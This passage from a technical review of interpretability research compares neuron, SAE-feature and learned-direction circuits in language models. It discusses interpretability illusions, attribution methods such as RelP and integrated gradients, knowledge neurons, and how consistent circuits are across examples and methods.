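The distinction between true and illusory directions in the toy network depends on the coordinates used for its hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues show this themselves by rotating the layer so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the first coordinate. In the rotated network, that coordinate carries x to the output, another is disconnected from the output, and the third is dormant, meaning it is always zero. The original unit 3 is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates, so by the same reasoning it would be the illusory direction.

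Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" altogether. They regard such directions as facts about distributed representations that interpretability methods should be able to find. All five developers of DAS co-wrote the reply.

Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction fail the test. Unit 3 of the toy network is partly disconnected, because raising h_3 by 2 and lowering h_2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it produces only 20 per cent of the original effect. The test would therefore reject the one direction that both sides accept.

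The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch has its full effect again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes the objection. Their broader point still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction does at least as well as unit 3 in both versions of the test. It has its full effect with rescaling and keeps 40 per cent without it.

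In GPT-2, the test separates the directions more clearly, since the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual direction. Wu and colleagues raise a different objection here, that the low MLP figure is a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that a percentage reduction in preference can look large even if the model's answer never changes. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so it is substantial for one direction in one component to consistently shift the preference by nearly half.

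The MLP may also contain two signals about position that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out, but think it unlikely because the same kind of direction appears with random weights. They add that to make the MLP direction a natural coordinate, as in the rotated toy network, one would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider the boundary between the two meaningful because different components seem to do different jobs.

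That argument is reasonable, but it is about how to divide up a network, and the patch can't settle it because both sides can agree that changing the direction changes the output. For relevance scores, it is therefore useful to patch the whole component as well. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the direction's score is accurate for that patch but is weak evidence of what the component normally contributes.

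### Allowing any map at all

A rotation is a fairly restricted way to redescribe a layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map, including nonlinear ones. They proved that such a map can make any network match any algorithm for the task it solves, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that every layer preserves all information about the input, that for each possible output every layer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the network solves the task.

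A layer that preserves all information about the input determines every intermediate variable of every algorithm on that input. A sufficiently complex map can separate these variables into different coordinates. When the test changes those coordinates, the map's inverse can convert them into whatever activations produce the desired output. The map then performs the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

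Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a task like the one with two names. With these maps, untrained models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the largest model came close to 100 per cent only once it was fully trained, and this accuracy rose roughly in step with its performance on the task.

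The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, for instance, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

These results give a reason to prefer linear directions that does not depend on how networks store concepts. If only linear maps are allowed, the test can still fail on an untrained model, so passing it is informative. But the restriction is not a complete safeguard, because the direction in the random MLP was also linear.

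### Comparing two bases fairly

Accurate scores and steep curves can both result from the choice of basis, so a comparison between units and other directions has to hold several things fixed.

The most obvious control is to ablate the same number of directions in each basis, but this doesn't guarantee equal flexibility. When PRCA is compared with single channels, for example, researchers can tune every entry of a learned direction but can only pick a channel from a list. An SAE with 32,768 features also offers many more candidates for a ten-member circuit than the layer itself does. Researchers can limit this advantage by choosing the directions and their ranking on one set of inputs and measuring faithfulness on another.

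The ablations being compared should also be similar in size. In the example with a = (3, 1), zeroing unit 1 removes 90 per cent of the activation vector's squared length and 75 per cent of the output. Zeroing the first direction after the 45-degree rotation removes 80 per cent of the squared length and the entire output. If the first axis points along a, ablating it removes the whole activation vector, so a large effect is expected. Plotting the output against the share of squared length removed, as well as against k, would show these differences in size.

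The replacement value can favour one basis over another. If a unit has an activation of 3 on every input and a sensitivity of 1, replacing its activation with zero has an effect of 3, while replacing it with the average has no effect. Zero is a normal value for a neuron after a ReLU, but not necessarily for a rotated coordinate. Removing the 45-degree direction from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), and no ReLU can output −1. Later layers may respond strangely to such a vector, so a poor result for the rotated direction could be due to the unusual input rather than poor scores.

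For an SAE, the result also depends on what happens to the reconstruction error. Take the earlier SAE whose two features score 2 and 1.4 and whose error scores 0.6, and consider a circuit that contains only the first feature. With a linear readout, we get:

| Treatment of the error | Faithfulness of the first feature |
|---|---|
| Ablated in both the circuit and the empty baseline | 0.50 |
| Kept in both | 0.59 |
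| Kept in the circuit but ablated in the baseline | 0.65 |

Units have no error term, so keeping the SAE's error term without counting it gives the SAE circuit a contribution that the unit circuit doesn't get. Ablating the error term is stricter, but it also penalises the SAE for poor reconstruction, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong features. Reporting results both with and without the error term would separate the two faults.

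A faithfulness curve needs a baseline. Random rotations of the basis provide one, and they can score surprisingly well. Consider a linear readout from a layer of 1,000 units, where the activation vector a and the readout vector c have a cosine of 0.1. After a random rotation, the average direction scores a thousandth of the total, but individual scores typically fall above or below that average by about ten times its size. Keeping only the 30 or so directions that score highest on that input is enough to reproduce the full output. Keeping every direction with a positive score gives about 3.7 times the full output, because it leaves out all the negative contributions.

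A circuit that uses 3 per cent of the units and has a faithfulness of 1 on one input may be no better than chance. Researchers can test this by applying many random rotations, ranking the new coordinates by the same method, and comparing the faithfulness curves. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of control in their ablation experiments.

Learned directions need a stricter control than a random rotation, because a search selected them. Researchers should also run the same search on a network or layer with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues did. If it finds equally good directions there, the test has measured the power of the search rather than what the network learned.

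## Do neurons or SAE features give smaller and more faithful circuits in language models?

Two studies compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features on the same grammatical tasks. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found that SAE features gave much smaller circuits. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits after changing which values count as neurons and which attribution method ranks them. Each change made the neuron circuits smaller.

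### A large advantage for SAE features

Both studies tested subject-verb agreement. A language model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should give "have" a higher probability than "has". In the simplest of the four sentence templates, the verb comes right after the subject, as in "The parents are". The other three add a phrase or a clause, which may put a second noun between the subject and its verb.

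Marks and colleagues ranked the SAE features of Pythia-70M, kept those above a threshold and replaced the rest with their averages. A node in the resulting circuits is one feature or neuron at one position in the sentence, so a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. Circuits of fewer than 100 feature nodes reproduced most of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they repeated the procedure with neurons, they needed about 1,500 nodes to reproduce half of that preference. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, but they had to remove hundreds of neurons for the same effect.

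These counts favour SAE features because a whole error term counts as one node. Marks and colleagues say that error terms can't be fairly compared with neurons, so they also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing only those in the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

In this comparison, as in the interpretability ratings, the "neurons" were coordinates of a space with no privileged basis. The comparison left out MLP activations, which are what many researchers mean by neurons.

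The same limitation affects their experiment on biographies, in which a person removed gender-related features from a classifier of professions. They abandoned a version with neurons because a person could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used labelled data to find and remove the 55 neurons that mattered most for predicting gender. The classifier then predicted professions with 75.5 per cent accuracy, and its predictions matched gender 73.2 per cent of the time. Removing 55 features chosen in the same way gave 88.5 per cent accuracy and a 54.3 per cent match with gender.

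This is useful evidence from ordinary text, where sentences follow no template. But Marks and colleagues set the features to zero and the neurons to their averages, so the two interventions differed. We also can't tell from this result how well MLP activations would have done.

### Counting MLP activations as neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the grammatical comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural. They measured the output as the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They kept the highest-ranked nodes and replaced the others with their averages.

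They first ranked the nodes with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had done. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Both kinds of circuit came from the same model, so Llama being larger than Pythia can't explain the improvement.

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis of MLP activations. The effect of a single neuron shows how the choice of basis can change a circuit's size. The MLP's last matrix multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the results to the MLP's output coordinates. Suppose the activation is 1, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the model's final output rises by one whenever any of these four coordinates rises by one. The neuron's score is 2 and each output coordinate's score is 0.5, so a circuit can include the whole effect with either the one neuron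 or all four output coordinates.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so one neuron's effect may be spread over thousands of coordinates. The total relevance is the same over the neurons as over the output coordinates, because the map between them is linear. The difference in circuit size therefore comes from how that total is divided among the neurons or coordinates.

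The neurons' output weights also resemble an SAE's dictionary. They give 14,336 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the MLP's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, with none of the reconstruction error an SAE leaves. This makes it less surprising that MLP activations behave more like SAE features than like the coordinates of the MLP output.

### How RelP scores a neuron

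With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, the LRP-based method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had tested on whole MLPs.

RelP treats three quantities as constants in the backward pass: the attention weights, the number each normalisation layer divides by, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. In Llama, that nonlinearity is SiLU, which multiplies a value g by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with g. RelP holds σ(g) fixed, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant.

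This can make a large difference. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when g is about −1.28. The curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient gives g no relevance. RelP instead uses σ(g), about 0.22, as the slope, and multiplying that by g gives −0.28, the full value of the function.

Each MLP activation in Llama is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g) and both g and u depend on the block's input. If g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is 0.88 and the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. With σ(g) held fixed, multiplying either g or u by its gradient gives 5.28, so their relevance scores would add up to twice the activation. RelP's half rule divides both gradients by two, so g and u get 2.64 each. Without this rule, relevance would double every time it passed backward through an MLP.

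With these changes, RelP conserves relevance from layer to layer if biases are ignored. It needs only one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients in this study needs ten.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness score close to 0, comparable to SAE features. RelP also made SAE circuits for MLP outputs slightly smaller, but it did not help SAE features in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues ran all ablations in the original model, so RelP's approximations could affect which neurons were chosen for a circuit, but not how well that circuit performed.

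### Why the attribution method changed the verdict

The size of a circuit depends on how units are ranked as well as on the basis. Suppose ten neurons each supply a tenth of an output and the rest supply nothing. If the ranking is accurate, the top ten neurons form a complete circuit. But when one of those ten is ranked 1,000th, the circuit has to include the top 1,000 neurons to be complete.

A circuit found by ranking therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Arora and colleagues found larger neuron circuits with integrated gradients partly because that method ranked the neurons poorly. A better attribution method might make the SAE circuits smaller too, so the tie under RelP is only between the best circuits found so far.

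The version of integrated gradients that varies a layer's activations instead of the model's input may also have been weak. Arora and colleagues compared several methods on *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used the part that tests how well methods find circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. A method's score is the average distance between its faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better.

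| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients along activations | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients along inputs | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.08 |

RelP clearly beat the version of integrated gradients that was used on the grammatical tasks, but it only tied with the plain gradient. These results are for large components and may not carry over to neurons. They suggest that RelP's advantage on the grammatical tasks came partly from the weakness of the method it replaced.

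### Other data and other models

Researchers often want to trace a behaviour without building pairs of matching sentences, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking with only one sentence from each pair, using zero as the baseline for the scores. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than the other choices, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The results were similar when they set ablated activations to zero instead of the average. The sentences still followed the four templates, so the experiment did not test ordinary text.

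They also tested two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and they came close to the SAE circuits whether the SAE had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features. In the 9-billion-parameter model, MLP activations again did much better than MLP outputs and were competitive with an SAE of about 16,000 features.

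The Gemma results are strong evidence that MLP activations are a better choice than MLP outputs. They are weaker evidence that MLP activations do as well as SAE features, since "close" and "competitive" leave room for a modest gap. The wider SAE did not give noticeably smaller circuits, so the result for the 2-billion-parameter model does not depend on using an especially small dictionary.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. Two hundred neurons may be enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb, but a diagram of how neurons interact would be far too large to read.

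### The "Texas" circuit

Arora and colleagues also tested whether they could use neurons to reproduce a result from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who had used learned features to trace how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The learned features came from cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with a large set of sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones.

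Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to divide the sum of the model's five highest logits among its neurons, and kept every neuron that scored at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and seemed to carry no information about the task.

The circuit found for the Dallas question has 257 neurons. Their scores can't be separate shares of the output, because even at 0.5 per cent each they would add up to 128.5 per cent. RelP distributes the total again at each layer, so when an early neuron acts through a later one, both are credited with the same effect.

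They then chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand because their descriptions looked meaningful. A language model had written these descriptions in earlier work, based on the text that activates each neuron. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
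| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Not given |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

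This intervention is stronger evidence for the labels than the descriptions alone. But the researchers selected the neurons by their descriptions and chose one multiplier for each group, so they had some freedom to find effects that matched the labels. They did not test whether the 23 neurons could produce the answer without the other 234. A multiplier of −4 may also push a neuron far outside its usual range.

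Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron on all 50 questions, which left less room to select examples. They took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group and multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2. In most of the examples, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that a single neuron can have a large and consistent effect on an answer, but not that it is the only place where the model represents capitals.

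Arora and colleagues also ran an experiment on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose relevance scores separated sums ending in that digit from all other sums, and they found at least one that did this well. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had a higher relevance score on such a sum than on a randomly chosen other sum 99.9 per cent of the time.

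Some neurons might separate the sums by chance because the search covered so many. To check this, the researchers looked for neurons that track remainders irrelevant to decimal digits, such as the remainder after division by 3. None did much better than chance, so the neurons found for last digits are unlikely to be flukes of the search.

The automatic descriptions mostly missed this role. The description of that best neuron mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron responds to sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents. A relevance score can therefore show what a neuron does in a task when a description based on general text does not.

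Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions and for principled ways to group neurons. People had to group the neurons in the "Texas" circuit by hand.

### Transcoders and thresholded neurons

Reproducing the six groups does not show whether neurons or transcoder features give a smaller circuit, because the two studies used different models. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the tracing method at Anthropic in 2025, compared cross-layer transcoders with neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, that comparison used neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold.

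Arora and colleagues object that this comparison changes both the unit and the method for selecting units. A threshold on activation selects very active neurons even if the output doesn't depend on them, and drops neurons with small activations but large effects. The minimal comparison would apply the same gradient-based tracing method to both, and replace only the transcoder features with neurons.

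The objection is sound, and it matters because switching the ranking method to RelP was enough to remove the gap between neurons and SAE features. But the objection shows only that the earlier comparison can't settle the question. Transcoder features might still give smaller circuits in the comparison that Arora and colleagues propose.

### Finding a particular variable

A small circuit can reproduce an answer without revealing the steps that lead to it, so another part of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether a set of features carries a specific variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It scores the features by interchange intervention accuracy, as in the earlier tests of DAS.

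For most tasks, they worked in the residual stream. They used labelled examples to select the relevant coordinates or SAE features, and compared these with directions that DAS learned from the same kind of supervision. They also tried copying the whole activation vector. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
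|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Questions about colours: answer | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Questions about colours: position of the answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Two-digit addition: carried 1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Cities: continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Cities: country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
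| Cities: language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

SAE features did worse than plain coordinates on every variable. They also did worse on all eight variables in Gemma 2 2B, though by only one or two points on three of them. If we use each method's best layer instead of the average, SAE features do better in 3 of the 16 comparisons, by one point each time.

DAS had the highest average in every case except addition in Gemma, where no method did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a "carry the one" variable, or may not represent it linearly. A separate test on GPT-2 Small used the outputs of four attention heads and did not include SAEs. In that test, DAS was clearly better than selected coordinates at finding which name was the subject, but almost tied with them at finding that name's position.

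DAS's success is unsurprising, since it was the only method that could adjust its directions to fit the variable. The more informative result is that selecting from SAE features, which were trained to separate concepts, worked no better than selecting from the original coordinates.

This isn't evidence that single coordinates carry the variables, because the method can select many coordinates together and the score doesn't reward a short list. Mueller and colleagues also use "neuron" to mean one dimension of any hidden vector, so the result isn't about neurons in the sense used by Arora and colleagues. Testing randomly rotated coordinates in the same way would show whether the original ones have any advantage.

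The benchmark and the grammatical tasks therefore measure different things, because an SAE might split a variable across many features, or mix it with other variables, and still give a small circuit for the final answer.

### An open competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which researchers could submit new methods to the benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods. Only one team worked on finding variables, and it submitted two extensions of DAS that use nonlinear functions during training.

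Both extensions beat ordinary DAS by a wide margin on the questions about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. The simpler one scored 84 per cent for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The more flexible one did no better than the simpler one on these questions. On addition, the simpler one scored 53 per cent, about the same as DAS.

Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method might find a variable that the model does not use. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem with untrained models, which would also be a useful control here.

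The other teams searched for circuits of large components. Combining several attribution methods often helped, as did removing connections whose effects changed sign between data samples. No method was best on every measure. None of the ten entries compared neurons with SAE features, so the competition did not change the benchmark's result for them.

### What a sentence template can show

The evidence that neuron circuits are about the same size as SAE feature circuits comes mainly from subject-verb agreement, which depends on whether a noun is singular or plural. Singular and plural nouns are common in text, so training would favor giving the distinction its own neurons. SAEs also reproduce common features more reliably than rare ones. A rare concept may share its neurons with many others or lack a stable SAE feature, and results on subject-verb agreement don't show which problem is worse.

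Templates also make small circuits easier to find. When Marks and colleagues ablated a node, they replaced it with its average at the same position in similar sentences. This average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a noun follows "The", so the circuit only has to restore the difference between singular and plural. On ordinary text, averages would preserve less of the information relevant to each sentence, so faithful circuits would probably be larger for both neurons and SAE features.

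Pairs of sentences make the scores easier to interpret, however. A neuron's score depends on how much its activation changes when the noun changes from singular to plural. If the neuron also responds to an unrelated concept that is the same in both sentences, that part of its activation cancels out. The score can then be attributed to the change in grammatical number, even if the neuron is polysemantic.

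Arora and colleagues found that one neuron in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations seem to occur on plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, though less clearly. The automatic description of its positive activations mentions only the Portuguese word "podem". Someone who relied on that description would not expect the neuron to matter in an English sentence about secretaries, but its score on the paired sentences shows that it does.

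Pairs of texts are less helpful when a concept is hard to change by itself. Replacing "secretary" with "secretaries" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but changing whether a text is sarcastic may require rewriting all of it. The score would then also reflect every other difference between the two texts. To compare neurons and SAE features on such concepts, researchers would need to rank both with the same method, report the SAE's error terms separately, and test the circuits on text not generated from a template.

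## Do the same neurons score high across inputs, tasks and methods?

Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement by applying one attribution method to sentences with a single template. Other sets of neurons might have worked as well, and might have scored highest with different sentences or another method.

Suppose a concept gives ten neurons an activation of 1 each, and the model answers correctly whenever these activations add up to at least 5. Any five of the neurons are enough, and there are 252 ways to choose them. All ten contribute equally, so tiny errors in their scores decide which five rank highest. Those five would form a perfectly faithful circuit, even though the model uses the other five just as much. If someone deleted them to remove the concept, the model would still answer correctly because the other five would be enough.

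If the correct answer needs a sum of 10, every neuron is necessary. But the scores are still tied, so two rankings could disagree about the top five. We therefore can't infer from disagreement between rankings whether the neurons are redundant or each one is necessary.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known strong claim based on neuron scores is that a language model expresses each fact through a handful of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, which has 36,864 MLP neurons and can fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron with integrated gradients on the probability of the correct answer, raising only that neuron from zero to its actual value. Apart from a small numerical error, the score should therefore equal the drop in that probability when only that neuron is set to zero, which makes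 it causally accurate for single neurons by definition.

Dai and colleagues also required neurons to score high across different wordings of the same fact. They wrote each fact using about nine templates on average. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum, and then kept only those that appeared for most of the prompts. They reasoned that the neurons for grammar or wording would differ between prompts, while those for the fact would stay the same.

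This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.

The small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure. Dai and colleagues started by requiring a neuron to appear for 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5. The effects of changing the neurons are better evidence, but they don't rule out the involvement of other neurons.

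A comparison in the same study shows why stability alone is not enough. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation and applied the same filter, an average of 3.96 neurons per fact recurred across prompts. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5 per cent. Even facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 of these neurons, so many of them are probably active on almost any text.

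Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one BERT neuron with high scores for both "this" and "that", and another with high scores for both "these" and "those". Suppressing the neurons changed the words' probabilities but had little effect on which word the model preferred.

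The two studies are compatible, because a 29 per cent fall in the correct answer's probability, for example from 0.60 to 0.43, may still leave it the most likely answer. Niu and colleagues also found that the method picks up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. They conclude that the MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This mainly challenges how Dai and colleagues interpreted the neurons, because if a neuron consistently matters for singular determiners, that is still a stable causal finding.

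*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that store the same fact, where the model needs only one set to be active. The paper calls these neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each set may also store other facts, so the sets are not exact duplicates. If a fact has two such sets, zeroing one would do little damage, although the model may normally use both.

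### Circuits that change from example to example

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred across prompts, so their results don't show how much of each prompt's ranking the filter removed. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

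For each task, they scored the MLP activations on 1,000 examples using two methods. The first, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), takes the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs with different answers and multiplies it by the average gradient at five points between the inputs. The second was RelP, the LRP-based method that Arora and colleagues used.

Li and Subramani defined an example's circuit as the top 10 per cent of neurons on that example, and a task's consensus set as the neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They then set the consensus neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy on 200 other examples. They did the same for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

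| | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit covered by the consensus set (median) | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Extra loss from ablating the consensus set instead of a random set (share of original accuracy) | 49% | 50% | 56% | 11% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own set instead of another task's (percentage points) | 29.4 | 26.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

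The neuron circuits had little in common across examples. When a neuron had to appear in 75 per cent of the examples, coverage fell below 2 per cent, and at 85 per cent it was practically zero. But the circuits overlapped more than random circuits would. In random circuits, each neuron would appear in about 10 per cent of the examples, and almost none would appear in half.

The consensus neurons made up only about 4 per cent of a typical circuit, but ablating them removed about half of the models' accuracy beyond the effect of ablating a random set. The coverage figure counts every neuron equally, and a circuit with more than 20,000 neurons probably includes many with very small scores. However, coverage was also much lower for neurons than for heads and MLP blocks when the circuits contained only the top 1 per cent, so weak neurons probably don't fully explain the low coverage.

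The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable because a model has only a few hundred such components (about 1,200 in the largest case) and many tasks need the same MLP blocks. Ablating another task's circuit therefore did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. These circuits are little help in explaining how a model does a particular task. The neuron circuits are more specific to a task but describe fewer of its examples.

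The task of naming the recipient in a sentence was an exception. Ablating its consensus neurons did not change accuracy, so their consistently high scores across examples did not show that the model needed them for the answer.

### SAE features are not much more consistent

If neuron circuits vary because each neuron mixes several concepts, SAE features might be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs for the residual stream. On average, the consensus set covered 17.3 per cent of an example's circuit for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where coverage was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. SAEs four times as wide did no better on the three tasks tested.

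Features were also about as specific to a task as neurons. Ablating a task's own features removed 28.3 per cent more of its original accuracy than ablating another task's features did, compared with 29.7 per cent for neurons. Feature circuits did have the advantage of being smaller, with an average of 226 features in the consensus set compared with 2,242 neurons.

Much of this size difference comes from how Li and Subramani defined the circuits. They considered only features whose activation differed between the two inputs and took the top 10 per cent of those, which gave about 1,100 to 3,100 features per example. The top 10 per cent of neurons was about 24,000. The experiment also left the SAEs' reconstruction errors unchanged, so the ablations could not remove any information in those errors, which accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in one layer. The result is still a reason to doubt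 that a better dictionary alone would make circuits stable.

The features help to explain the exception. Ablating the 256 consensus features for naming the recipient left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top 10 per cent of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. This is plausible because the names differ too. However, each example's top 10 per cent contains at least four times as many features as the consensus set, so ablating it should do more damage anyway.

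### The same task scored by two methods

Attribution methods can disagree even about the same examples. Li and Subramani found neuron circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, and the Jaccard index between them (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either) averaged 0.16. If the two circuits are equally large, about 28 per cent of the neurons in each are also in the other. Random sets of this size would have an index of around 0.01.

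For heads and MLP blocks, the overlap index between circuits from different methods was 0.23. The index between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was 0.56, so changing the method altered these circuits more than changing the task did.

Both methods still found neurons that matter, since ablating either consensus set reduced accuracy by about the same amount. But the neurons shared by both sets could have caused most of that drop, so the result doesn't prove that there are two separate sets of important neurons. Researchers could test this by separately ablating the shared neurons and those unique to each method.

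If ablating the neurons found only by RelP had no effect, RelP probably ranked them too high. If ablating either method's unique group had an effect, the task would depend on more neurons than either method found. If only ablating both groups together had an effect, they might be backups for each other. Later layers could compensate for the ablations and complicate the results, so it would help to measure the groups' direct effects as well.

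### What averaging hides

Different rules for combining scores can also rank neurons differently on the same examples. Suppose neuron A scores 1 on every input, while neuron B scores 100 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACE* that averages hide the difference between such neurons, and propose a ranking that takes variation into account.

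RACE scores each neuron by how far the vector it adds to its MLP's output points in the direction of the whole output, not by the neuron's effect on the model's answer. It averages this number over many positions in the text and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With 100 observations, A keeps a score close to 1 and B drops to 0.

But the margin measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as the number of observations grows. With 10,000 observations, B's score rises to about 0.84, even though B is as uneven as before. So on a large body of text, RACE gives almost the same ranking as a plain average.

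The experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of Qwen3 4B on coding problems and set the top five MLP neurons in each layer to zero. They measured specificity as the logarithm of the relative loss on coding benchmarks divided by the loss on other benchmarks. Specificity was 2.91 for RACE, 2.79 for a plain average of the same measurements, and 0 for each neuron's average divided by its standard deviation, which gives consistency much more weight. A neuron that always makes a small contribution is consistent, but removing it may do very little.

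Even RACE's result varied between benchmarks, with accuracy falling from 84 per cent to zero on one coding benchmark but only from 82 to 74 per cent on the benchmark used to choose the neurons. These neurons may matter for something specific to the first benchmark, such as its format, rather than for coding in general.

Wang and colleagues averaged the positive scores from gradient times activation and removed the neurons with the highest averages. Coding accuracy collapsed, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark also fell, from 94 to 2 per cent. A neuron with a high average score on coding problems is therefore not necessarily specific to coding.

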